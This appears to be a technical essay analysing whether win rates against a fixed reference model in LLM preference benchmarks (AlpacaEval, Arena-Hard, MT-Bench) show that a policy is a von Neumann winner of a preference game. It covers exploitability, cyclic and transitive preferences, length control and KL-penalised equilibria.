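# Win rates against a fixed reference model as evidence of equilibrium in a preference game

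## What the benchmarks measure and what equilibrium requires

Most chatbot prompts have no answer key, so developers often compare language models by preference. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard score each model by how often the judge prefers its answers to those of one fixed reference model. The judge is usually a language model, because human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect.

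Some methods for training models on preference data aim for an equilibrium of a game between two competing models, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Papers on these methods often report benchmark win rates as evidence of success. If a model beats the reference model 90% of the time, whether it is close to unbeatable depends on what the 90% averages over and which opponents "unbeatable" is meant to cover.

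### The preference game

The basic object is the preference function. Write P(y ≻ y' | x) for the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y' when the prompt is x. The two directions sum to one:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x)

A tie counts as half a win for each side. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret the number as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y, so 0.7 can mean that 70% of people prefer it. With a single model as judge, the probability comes from randomness in the judge instead. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers repeatedly, with the same instructions and at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness. The outcome (win, tie or loss) still changed on 21.2% of prompts between two such runs, although the overall score moved by only about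 a point.

A policy π gives a probability to each possible response to each prompt. A language model is a policy, since it samples its text. The win rate of π against π' is the average preference when prompts come from some distribution ρ and each policy samples a response:

P(π ≻ π') = E[ P(y ≻ y' | x) ], with x from ρ, y from π(· | x) and y' from π'(· | x)

In the preference game two players each choose a policy, and each receives its win rate against the other as its payoff. The policy with the highest win rate against a given opponent is the best response to that opponent. A von Neumann winner is a policy that does as well as possible against its own worst opponent:

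π* ∈ argmax over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The highest win rate a policy can guarantee against every opponent is exactly one half. A policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, because swapping the two identical players gives P(π ≻ π) = 1 − P(π ≻ π). The second player can therefore always hold the first to one half by copying its policy, so no policy can guarantee more than that. By the same argument, the second player can never be sure of holding the first below one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if the players may randomize over a finite set of responses, the highest win rate the first can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second can hold it, so both are one half. A model with a maximum output length has finitely many possible responses, so a von Neumann winner exists.

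An equilibrium policy may have to randomize. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three equally large groups of people. The first group prefers y₂ to y₁, the second prefers y₁ to y₃, the third prefers y₃ to y₂, and each group is indifferent about every other pair. In the whole population, y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₂, each two thirds of the time. A policy that always gives the same response therefore loses to some other response two thirds of the time, while a policy that picks each with probability one third wins exactly half the time against any of them. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found such cycles in real judgments by both models and people.

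The same example shows how the equilibrium differs from the result of the more common way of training on preferences, which fits a Bradley-Terry model. That model gives each option one score and sets the log-odds of a win to the difference in scores, so it cannot represent a cycle. If the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, y₁ gets the highest score, and a policy that maximizes the score gives y₁ every time, even though y₂ still beats it almost two thirds of the time. The equilibrium policy changes only slightly from giving each option a third of the time.

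Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965 as a way of choosing between candidates in an election when majority preferences form a cycle, and Peter Fishburn worked out its properties in 1984. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery, meaning a lottery over candidates that no other lottery beats in the expected margin of votes. In *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) trace the term "von Neumann winner" to 2015 work by Dudík and colleagues on learning from comparisons between pairs of options. They credit Munos and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023, with naming the approach "Nash learning from human feedback".

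Exploitability measures how far a policy is from this standard. Tiapkin and colleagues define it as the shortfall from one half against the worst opponent:

Exploitability(π) = ½ − min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

Exploitability is never negative, since a copy of π is always among the opponents, and it is zero exactly when π is a von Neumann winner. In the example with equal groups, a policy that always gives y₁ has an exploitability of one sixth. Some papers instead report a duality gap, which for policies π₁ and π₂ is the highest win rate any policy can achieve against π₂ minus the lowest win rate π₁ can have against any policy. When both players use the same policy π, the first quantity is one minus the second, so the gap is 1 − 2 · min P(π ≻ π'), or twice the exploitability. A policy that wins 40% of the time against its worst opponent has an exploitability of 0.1 and a duality gap of 0.2.

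The opponent in this definition is a demanding one. A policy's win rate is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so there is always a best response that does not randomize. For each prompt it gives the one response that beats π most often there. Exploitability is therefore an average of separate shortfalls, one per prompt:

Exploitability(π) = E[ ½ − min over y' of P(π ≻ y' | x) ], with x from ρ

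None of the terms can be negative, so a von Neumann winner must win at least half the time against every response on every prompt that has positive probability. Strong results on algebra prompts cannot offset weak results on poetry prompts, as they can in an average win rate against one opponent.

Many training methods solve a slightly different game, which complicates any claim that they reach equilibrium. They add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the model from which training begins. In the version that Tiapkin and colleagues analyse, the payoff becomes

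P(π ≻ π') − β · KL(π ‖ start) + β · KL(π' ‖ start)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy has moved from the start and β sets the weight of the penalty. This game has a single equilibrium, which is convenient for proofs, but in general its equilibrium is not a von Neumann winner of the original game. With a small enough β it can come close to one.

### What each benchmark does

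The table gives the main designs. The AlpacaEval rows follow the project's own documentation, *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and the Arena-Hard v0.1 row follows Arena's post on that benchmark. The details for MT-Bench and the reference models for Arena-Hard v2.0 come from the summary of the original protocols in *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026). The information on the v2.0 judges comes from Yorke.

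| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference model | Judge | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Win rate |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate from a Bradley-Terry fit |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative writing) | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | The same, with an adjustment for style |
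| MT-Bench | 80 multi-turn questions | None by default | GPT-4 | Average grade from 1 to 10 |

AlpacaEval 1 is the closest of these to the payoff of the preference game. Its 805 instructions come from five earlier collections of test prompts. For each one, the judge sees the candidate's answer and the reference model's answer in random order and picks the better one. The score is the share of prompts that the candidate wins, with identical answers counting as half. AlpacaEval 2 keeps the prompts but replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability, computed from the likelihood that the judge assigns to each verdict. Averaging those probabilities gives a direct estimate of P(π ≻ reference) for that judge and those prompts. The *AlpacaEval* documentation reports a comparison of the judge's verdicts with those of crowd workers, but points out that this does not establish whether a win rate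 against a reference model is a good way to evaluate models.

Arena-Hard departs further from the raw payoff. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built it from 200,000 user queries on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They sorted the queries into about 4,000 topics, had a language model rate each query on seven qualities such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and drew two prompts from each of 250 highly rated topics. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt, then chooses among five verdicts, from a strong preference for one model's answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other's. It judges every pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

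Yorke explains that Arena-Hard's scoring counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight preference as one win and a tie as half a win. A model that wins slightly on 60% of the prompts and loses badly on the other 40% has a win rate of 60%, but with these weights it has 0.6 units of wins against 1.2 units of losses, a score of about 33%. An Arena-Hard score below 50% therefore does not show which of the two models wins more often.

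Arena-Hard then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the weighted verdicts and converts each fitted score back into a win rate against the reference model. The Bradley-Terry assumption about preferences has little effect here because every comparison involves the reference model. Without further adjustments, the fit just reproduces each candidate's weighted share of wins. The data contain no comparisons between candidates, so they cannot reveal a cycle among the candidates. The official v2.0 configuration adds an adjustment called style control, which uses regression to remove the estimated influence of features such as length and formatting.

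The reference model scores 50 against itself because the game is symmetric, so this score doesn't need to be measured. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists both reference models in its v2.0 results, o3-mini for hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing, at 50.0 with an error margin of zero.

MT-Bench often appears beside the other two benchmarks. In its usual form, the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a competing answer, and the score is the average grade rather than a win rate. Only the pairwise mode produces a win rate, and its default reference model is GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to Lushtaku and colleagues. Expressing an MT-Bench grade in terms of the preference game requires a further assumption about how grades turn into preferences.

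### Length control

AlpacaEval 2's default score also differs from the average of the judge's preferences, because it is adjusted for answer length. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, and developers can exploit this. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect with GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model itself. Telling the model to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

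Their remedy is a regression that estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It models the probability that candidate m beats reference model b on prompt x as

logistic( θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The first term is the difference in general quality between the two models. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this pair of models. In the last term, γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt, estimated jointly from all the models on the leaderboard, and the ψ coefficients let models differ in how they respond to difficulty. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities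 over the 805 prompts to get the length-controlled win rate.

The adjustment serves its intended purpose well. The detailed version of GPT-4 Turbo drops from 64.3% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rises from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjusted score also keeps the formal properties of a win rate. Two models' scores against each other sum to one, and a model scores 50% against itself.

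The length-controlled win rate is the payoff of a different game from the one defined by the judge's raw verdicts, and the difference matters for exploitability. In the raw game, the detailed version of GPT-4 Turbo beats the ordinary version 64.3% of the time, so the ordinary version has an exploitability of at least 0.143 under that judge. In the length-controlled game, the same opponent shows only that exploitability is at least 0.016. The length-controlled game may be closer to what people want from a chatbot, but a method trained on raw verdicts is designed to find an equilibrium of the raw game, so a length-controlled score is evidence about a game the method was not solving.

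The two scores can also differ widely under deliberate manipulation. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where the answer was much better than the reference model's and about equally long. The resulting system had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but an early form of the regression raised it to 25.9% by attributing the losses to length. Adding a penalty on the length coefficient reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

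### One column and one row

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the two quantities are related. Each policy has a row and a column, and each cell gives the percentage of the time that the row policy beats the column policy. Cells that mirror each other across the diagonal sum to 100, and every diagonal cell is 50. R is the reference model.

| | R | A | B | C | Lowest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
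| **R** | 50 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 10 |
| **A** | 90 | 50 | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| **B** | 70 | 65 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| **C** | 55 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 40 |

A fixed-reference benchmark measures the win rates in column R, where policy A leads with 90. Exploitability depends on the lowest entry in a policy's row. For A, that is 35 against B, which is 15 points below an even win rate of 50. Policy B scores 70 on the benchmark, but no policy in the table beats it, so B is the von Neumann winner among these four policies.

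Benchmarks measure only one column of the win-rate table, the results against a single reference model, because the whole table takes far more comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured the whole table for 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. This took 173,250 comparisons per judge, compared with 16,500 for one column. They also found that the ranking depends on which model is used as the reference.

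Dubois and colleagues note that their regression, once fitted to verdicts against one reference model, can predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard. These predictions could fill in the table without judging every pair directly. With the length term at zero, however, the formula gives each model a single score on each prompt and derives every preference from the difference between two scores, which makes it a Bradley-Terry model on any one prompt. The predicted table would therefore show no cycle on a single prompt, even if the judge's real preferences contained many.

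Even a complete table of 22 models would not be enough to compute exploitability. The minimum in the definition runs over every policy, including those that nobody has trained, while an evaluation can include only a finite number of opponents. The lowest measured entry in a row therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. Adding an opponent can raise this bound but never reduce it.

On version 1 of AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4 beat text-davinci-003 on 95.3% of prompts. On version 2, which used the same prompts, GPT-4 had a raw win rate of 23.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. The judge also changed, so the two figures do not come from exactly the same game. Under the second judge, though, GPT-4's exploitability was at least 0.264, which the 95.3% win rate did not indicate.

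## What one win rate proves when preferences can be cyclic

### Scores below one half

GPT-4's losses to GPT-4 Turbo put a floor under its exploitability, and the same step works in any preference game. Suppose that policy π has a win rate of w against a reference model R, and that R is one of the opponents the game allows. The lowest win rate of π over all opponents cannot be higher than its win rate against this one, so

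Exploitability(π) ≥ ½ − w

If w is below one half, the right-hand side is positive, so π is not a von Neumann winner. This holds whether or not preferences are cyclic and regardless of how good R is.

For example, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two small models trained with Direct Nash Optimization, a method designed to approach the equilibrium of a preference game. With GPT-4o as both opponent and judge, the length-controlled win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. If GPT-4o is an allowed opponent in the length-controlled game, the trained Llama model has an exploitability of at least 0.047 and the trained Mistral model at least 0.316.

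The inequality applies to the true win rate, which a benchmark only estimates. With 805 prompts and an independent win or loss on each, the standard error near 50% is about 1.8 points, so a measured win rate of 48% is weak evidence that the true rate is below 50%.

Results for individual prompts can give a higher floor than the average does. Let w(x) be the win rate of π against R on prompt x. Consider an opponent that copies R on every prompt where w(x) is below one half and copies π everywhere else. Against this opponent π wins w(x) of the time on the first kind of prompt and exactly half the time on the rest, so

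Exploitability(π) ≥ E[ max(0, ½ − w(x)) ], with x from ρ

A policy that always wins on 90% of prompts and always loses on the other 10% therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.05, despite its 90% win rate. Benchmarks rarely provide the data for this calculation, because they usually sample one answer per model for each prompt. A policy with a 90% chance of winning on every prompt would also lose on about 10% of them, but the formula gives zero for that policy. Distinguishing the two policies requires repeated samples on the same prompts.

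### Scores above one half

When w is above one half, ½ − w is negative, so the inequality adds no information, since exploitability is never negative. Nor does the win rate give an upper bound on exploitability below the maximum of one half. Consider a game with one prompt and three responses, y, r and z. Policy π always gives y, the reference model always gives r, and y beats r with probability w above one half. If z always beats y, π has an exploitability of one half. If z always loses to y, π is a von Neumann winner. The benchmark never compares y with z, so the score is w in both games. Even a score of 100% is compatible with any exploitability from zero to one half.

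If z beats r by more than y does, z may just be a better response that π has not found, and further training to beat R could reasonably be expected to find it. In a cycle, however, z can beat y but lose to r, and training to beat R then moves the policy away from z.

### A game with three responses

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, compared training methods on a game small enough to solve by hand. (How the methods behaved on it is a matter for the experiments with a known preference oracle.) There is one prompt with three possible responses, a, b and c:

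- P(b ≻ a) = 0.9
- P(c ≻ b) = 0.9
- P(a ≻ c) = 0.8

Each response beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, so no single response is safe. Let a policy give a, b and c with probabilities p, q and r, which sum to one. Its win rates are

- against a: 0.5p + 0.9q + 0.2r = ½ + 0.4q − 0.3r
- against b: 0.1p + 0.5q + 0.9r = ½ − 0.4p + 0.4r
- against c: 0.8p + 0.1q + 0.5r = ½ + 0.3p − 0.4q

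A von Neumann winner needs all three to be at least one half. That requires 0.4q ≥ 0.3r, r ≥ p and 0.3p ≥ 0.4q, which link into a chain:

0.4q ≥ 0.3r ≥ 0.3p ≥ 0.4q

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so every inequality in it must be an equality. Hence r = p and q = ¾p. Since the probabilities sum to one, the only solution is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), the equilibrium that Liu and colleagues report. The weight on each response is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The smallest margin is a's win over c, so b gets the least weight.

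As a check, the policy's win rate is (2 + 2.7 + 0.8)/11 against a, (0.4 + 1.5 + 3.6)/11 against b and (3.2 + 0.3 + 2)/11 against c. Each equals 5.5/11, or one half.

The next table gives the score of several policies under each possible choice of reference, in percent, along with their exploitability.

| Policy | Reference a | Reference b | Reference c | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 50 | 10 | 80 | 0.40 |
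| Always b | 90 | 50 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Always c | 20 | 90 | 50 | 0.30 |
| Each a third of the time | 53.3 | 50 | 46.7 | 0.033 |
| Von Neumann winner | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When a is the reference, "always b" has the highest win rate, 90%, and its exploitability of 0.4 is also the highest possible in this game. The von Neumann winner has a win rate of 50%, the same as the reference model against itself. "Always c" has the lowest win rate but is less exploitable than "always b".

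The same pattern holds for intermediate policies, which replace a share t of the von Neumann winner's responses with b. Such a policy scores 50 + 40t percent against a and 50 − 40t percent against c, so its exploitability is 0.4t. Each point gained on the benchmark lowers the win rate against c by one point. A training run along this path would produce a steadily rising score, and at 70% the policy would have an exploitability of 0.2.

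### Best response and minimax

The policy that scores highest against a fixed reference model R is the best response to R, but it need not be a von Neumann winner. If R always gives response a, the best policy is "always b"; if R always gives b, it is "always c"; and if R always gives c, it is "always a". For any R in this example, some other policy scores at least as high as the equilibrium policy.

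Some policy that does not randomize is always a best response to a fixed reference, so the equilibrium policy, which has to randomize here, cannot be the only policy with the highest win rate. Randomizing can still raise the worst-case win rate, which is 10% for "always a", 10% for "always b" and 20% for "always c", but 50% for a suitable mixture of the three. A win rate against a single reference does not measure this improvement.

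The best-known formal defence of win rates does not remove this difficulty. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that meets two conditions. For a fixed prompt and pair of responses, the evaluation must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. It must also weight prompts, responses and opposing responses by how often they occur. The evaluation can average any increasing function of the preference probability, and the plain win rate is the simplest case.

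However, their theorem assumes a given opponent. Zhang and Ranganath point out that different opponents generally lead to different optimal policies, except under the Bradley-Terry model. Their weighting condition also excludes exploitability as an evaluation measure, because it requires a mixture's score to be the average of its parts' scores. The theorem therefore supports win rate as a measure of performance against a chosen opponent, but does not show whether performance against that opponent is what matters. They also doubt that the constant-sum game is the only one worth solving, and describe games in which both players optimize other functions of the preference probability.

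In some games a score above one half is even evidence against equilibrium. Suppose that a von Neumann winner π* gives the reference response with some probability s that is greater than zero and less than one. No policy π can win more than half the time against π*, so a win rate of w above one half against that one response must be paid for with losses against the other responses in π*. Averaging over those responses gives

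Exploitability(π) ≥ s(w − ½)/(1 − s)

In the three-response game with a as the reference, s is 4/11, so a score of 90% means the exploitability is at least 0.23 (the true value is 0.4). The bound is of little use for real prompts, because nobody knows π* and any particular long answer probably has a tiny probability under it. But it does show that a higher score can be evidence against equilibrium, not just uninformative about it.

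The benchmark score also doesn't show whether a new model version beats the previous one. If training moves from a policy that always gives c to one that always gives b, the score against a rises from 20% to 90%, although the new policy loses to the old one nine times out of ten. If training moves from b to c instead, the new policy wins 90% of its comparisons with the old one, but the score against a falls by 70 points. Tsai and colleagues note that, in theory, each exact update in Direct Nash Optimization produces a policy that wins at least half the time against the previous one, but that this guarantee does not imply that benchmark scores rise at every iteration or that the trained model overtakes a fixed teacher.

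Liu and colleagues use the mismatch to help explain why COMAL, their equilibrium-seeking method, scored 41.3 on Arena-Hard when applied to Llama 3 8B, behind a rival method at 43.8. They note that Arena-Hard compares each model with only one fixed baseline, which does not fully match their objective, and that they used the rival's best checkpoint but COMAL's last. The explanation is fair, but they also cite COMAL's good results on AlpacaEval, which uses a fixed reference model too, as a sign that the method generalizes. If a modest score against one opponent is poor evidence that a policy is far from equilibrium, the same reasoning makes a high score poor evidence that it is close.

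### A weak reference model

If we add a fourth response d that a, b and c each beat 95% of the time, the equilibrium stays the same. Response a does better than d against every possible opponent, so a von Neumann winner never gives d, and the old equilibrium beats d 95% of the time.

If d is the reference instead, "always a", "always b", "always c" and the von Neumann winner all score 95%, though their exploitabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. A policy that answers d a fraction u of the time scores 95 − 45u percent, whatever it does the rest of the time, so the score measures only how often the policy gives the bad answer, d. That can be useful early in training, when bad answers are common, but it cannot distinguish between policies that have stopped giving them. The floor on exploitability does not help either, since even "always d" scores 50%.

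If the three good responses a, b and c had slightly different win rates against d, say 96%, 95% and 94%, the benchmark would rank "always a" first. But those win rates don't depend on how a, b and c do against one another.

Munos and colleagues published win rates showing that models with similar results against a weak reference can differ much more against each other. They trained 13 models to summarize text, all from the same starting policy, and had the language model PaLM 2 Large judge every pair. All 13 beat the starting policy between 94.3% and 99.0% of the time. The model with the highest of those win rates, which was trained conventionally on a reward model, lost 59.8% of its comparisons with a model that had beaten the starting policy 98.2% of the time. The model with the lowest lost to each of the other 12, in 64% to 85% of comparisons.

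Munos and colleagues trained that last model specifically as a best response to the starting policy. An exact best response under PaLM 2's preferences would have scored highest against that policy, but their model scored lowest. This is possible because its training used a learned preference model instead of PaLM 2 and penalized moving away from the starting policy. So a model trained to beat one opponent can still do worse against it than other models do, and the claim that the best response leads the leaderboard holds only for exact optimization under the judge's own preferences.

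### A strong reference model

The major benchmarks use strong reference models. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, was among the best models available when AlpacaEval 2 adopted it. If preferences have no cycles, beating such a model 90% of the time is some evidence that a policy has no serious weakness. How much the same win rate shows when preferences are cyclic depends on the sense in which the reference model is strong.

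A strong reference can mean one with a high average win rate against the other models. In the three-response game, c averages 55% against the other two responses, b averages 50% and a averages 45%, so c is the strongest reference by this standard. The policy with the highest win rate against c is "always a", at 80%. But that policy has an exploitability of 0.4, and a is the weakest of the three responses by the same average.

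The average is even less informative on a leaderboard with many weak entries. If nine responses like d are added to the original three, and a beats each of the new ones 95% of the time, a's average win rate against the other responses rises from 45% to about 86%, even though it still loses to b 90% of the time.

Strength could also mean closeness to equilibrium, which would make the von Neumann winner the ideal reference. No policy can score above 50% against it. But in the three-response game every policy scores exactly 50%, because the von Neumann winner wins half the time against each response. "Always b", with an exploitability of 0.4, gets the same score as a copy of the reference. When d is included, a policy that gives d with probability u scores 50 − 45u percent. This is always 45 points below its score against d, so the best possible reference and the worst one, d, rank all policies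 in the same order.

A score of 50% against a von Neumann winner is therefore necessary for equilibrium but not sufficient. "Always a" loses to b, "always b" loses to c, and "always c" loses to a, so each needs a different opponent to expose it. An evaluation can expose "always b", for example, only if it includes an opponent that gives c often enough, and no measure of the reference's overall strength identifies that opponent.

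### Equilibria that may lose to the reference

The lower bound on exploitability assumes that the reference model is an allowed opponent, and equilibrium claims usually restrict which opponents are allowed. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík et al., 2015) defines a von Neumann winner as a randomized policy that beats or ties every policy in a given policy space. Tsai and colleagues likewise define equilibrium relative to a policy class. Liu and colleagues allow only policies whose responses all have positive probability under the starting policy. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) limits its analysis to policies with exactly the same set of possible responses as the starting policy.

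A restriction like this can make a policy an equilibrium when it isn't one in the full game. Suppose the starting policy in the three-response game never gives c, so only mixtures of a and b are allowed. Then "always b" is the von Neumann winner, and so an exact equilibrium of the smaller game, because it beats a and ties with itself. But its win rate against a reference model that gives c is 10%, and its exploitability in the full game is 0.4.

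For language models, the formal restriction on responses excludes very little. A model normally gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so the starting policy could almost always produce the reference model's answers. The network's capacity to learn is a more serious limit. An eight-billion-parameter model may be unable to answer like GPT-4o with any setting of its weights. If an equilibrium claim covers only policies that the smaller network can represent, a loss to GPT-4o does not refute it. But such a claim is much weaker than "unbeatable" suggests, and a user who can choose between the two models has little reason to care about it.

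A narrow policy class may also contain no von Neumann winner. If only the three policies "always a", "always b" and "always c" are allowed, each loses to another, and the lowest exploitability is 0.3. The existence proof assumes that players can randomize over the available policies, and a single trained network may not be able to reproduce the resulting mixture.

Another exception arises when the game penalizes moving away from the starting policy, because the equilibrium of the penalized game can lose to some opponents. In the three-response game with the settings from Liu and colleagues' experiments, the starting policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. At equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(P(y ≻ π)/β), where π is the equilibrium policy. Solving this numerically gives probabilities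 of about 0.275, 0.280 and 0.445. That policy wins about 48% of the time against a, 57% against b and 47% against c, so its exploitability is about 0.03.

If the reference is *a*, a training method that solved the penalized game perfectly would score below 50%. The lower bound on exploitability would still hold, and the policy can be beaten in the original game. But the low score would not show that the method had failed to reach the equilibrium it was designed to find.

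How far below one half such an equilibrium can score depends on the reference model. In the penalized game, the equilibrium policy π gets a payoff of at least one half against any opponent R. Moving the penalty terms to the other side gives

P(π ≻ R) ≥ ½ + β · KL(π ‖ start) − β · KL(R ‖ start)

The guarantee weakens as the reference model gets further from the starting policy, and for long answers it can become very weak. Suppose R always gives one particular 300-token answer, and the starting policy assigns each token a probability of one half. The divergence of R from the starting policy is then 300 · ln 2, or about 208. Even with β as small as 0.001, the last term lowers the guaranteed score by about 21 points.

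Tiapkin and colleagues show that when the starting policy chooses uniformly among Y responses, the penalty adds at most β log Y to exploitability. With three responses and β = 0.1, this limit is 0.11. For answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log Y is about 10,800, so the limit is below the maximum exploitability of one half only if β is less than about 0.00005.

The starting policy is the only reference against which the penalty cannot explain a win rate below 50%. Its divergence from itself is zero, so the last term disappears and the equilibrium policy must win at least half the time, as Tiapkin and colleagues also show in one of their proofs. In the numerical example, it wins about 52% of the time. If a trained model's true win rate against its own starting policy is below 50%, under the training oracle and on the training distribution of prompts, the model has reached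 neither the original equilibrium nor the penalized one.

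## What one win rate proves when preferences are transitive

A defender of fixed-reference scores can object that cyclic games are the wrong test, because cycles may be rare in real judgments. The Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cycles, is the most favourable case for the benchmarks.

### Subtracting log-odds

Take a single prompt, and suppose that each policy always gives the same response to it. The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is their logarithm. If A, B and the reference R have quality scores s_A, s_B and s_R, the Bradley-Terry model gives

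logit P(A ≻ R) = s_A − s_R

logit P(B ≻ R) = s_B − s_R

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reference model's score:

logit P(A ≻ B) = logit P(A ≻ R) − logit P(B ≻ R)

Two policies' win rates against R therefore predict how often one would beat the other, even if nobody has compared them directly. A policy that beats R 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and one that beats R 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. The odds between them are 9 to 19, so the first policy loses 68% of their comparisons. It loses 92% against a policy that beats R 99% of the time.

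Zhang and Ranganath prove that the choice of reference changes neither this prediction nor which policy is the best response. The best policy always gives the response with the highest quality score, which makes the policy a von Neumann winner. In this setting, a higher score means a better policy.

### The unknown ceiling

Even here, a score does not determine exploitability. Let w be a policy's score and w* the highest score that any policy could reach against the same reference. The policy that reaches w* is also the worst opponent for all the others, so the subtraction rule gives

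Exploitability = w*(1 − w) / [w*(1 − w) + w(1 − w*)] − ½

A benchmark measures w but not w*, which depends on the best response that exists, whether or not any model has ever produced it. For a policy that scores 90%, the possibilities include:

| Best attainable score | Exploitability at a score of 90% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.42 |
| 99.9% | 0.49 |

The top entry on a leaderboard shows that w* is at least that high, but nothing on the leaderboard limits it from above.

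Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model and keeps the best. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that if the judge ranks all answers without ties, the best of n answers from R beats a single answer from R with probability n/(n + 1). Scores of 90%, 95% and 99% therefore correspond to the best of 9, 19 and 99 answers. In a match between the best of n and the best of m, each of the n + m draws is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first wins with probability n/(n + m). Subtracting log-odds gives the same result. If R's answers are varied enough that more draws keep producing better ones, the best of 99 loses almost every time to the best of a million. A policy with a score of 99% then has an exploitability close to the maximum of one half.

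The ceiling can also be low. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which the win rate levels off at 75%, however large n is. A reference model R that gives the best answer half the time would produce this ceiling, because a policy that always gives the best answer would tie with R on half of its draws and win on the rest. If R gives the single best response with probability s, no policy can score above 1 − s/2. A policy can therefore be perfect on a prompt where it scores 75% and far from perfect on one where it scores 99%.

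### Differences near 100%

The subtraction rule also shows why small differences between high scores matter. The odds that B beats A are

(w_B / w_A) × (1 − w_A) / (1 − w_B)

When both scores are near 100%, the first factor is close to one, so the odds are roughly the ratio of the two loss rates. A policy at 99% loses to the reference half as often as one at 98%, and wins about 67% of their head-to-head comparisons. A policy at 99.9% loses to the reference a tenth as often as one at 99%, and wins 91% of their comparisons. By contrast, a policy at 51% beats one at 50% only 51% of the time.

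Benchmarks can barely measure such differences. With 805 independent wins or losses, the standard error at 99% is about 0.35 points. Two policies with true win rates one standard error below and above 99% would split their own comparisons 32 to 68. (Reference models that nearly always win or lose also make it harder to rank the other models.)

### Transitivity without Bradley-Terry

Under ordinary transitivity, if A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, then A beats C more than half the time. The Bradley-Terry model also determines how often A beats C from the other two win rates. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 77.8% of the time under the model. Transitivity alone would hold even if A beat C only 51% of the time.

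Without the fixed margins, even the ranking can be wrong. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, describe a family of transitive three-player games in which a single rating per player can put the top two players in the wrong order. In one such game, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the von Neumann winner, but with player 3 as the reference, player 1 scores 55% and player 2 scores 95%. Subtracting the log-odds of these scores gives a predicted win rate of 94% for player 2 against player 1, when the true rate is 45%. If player 1 beat player 2 99% of the time instead, the game would still be transitive and the scores against player 3 would not change, but player 2's exploitability would rise from 0.05 to 0.49.

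Transitivity alone implies that if a policy beats R, any response that beats the policy must also beat R. Responses that lose to R therefore cannot beat the policy. The stronger R is, the more responses a win against it rules out.

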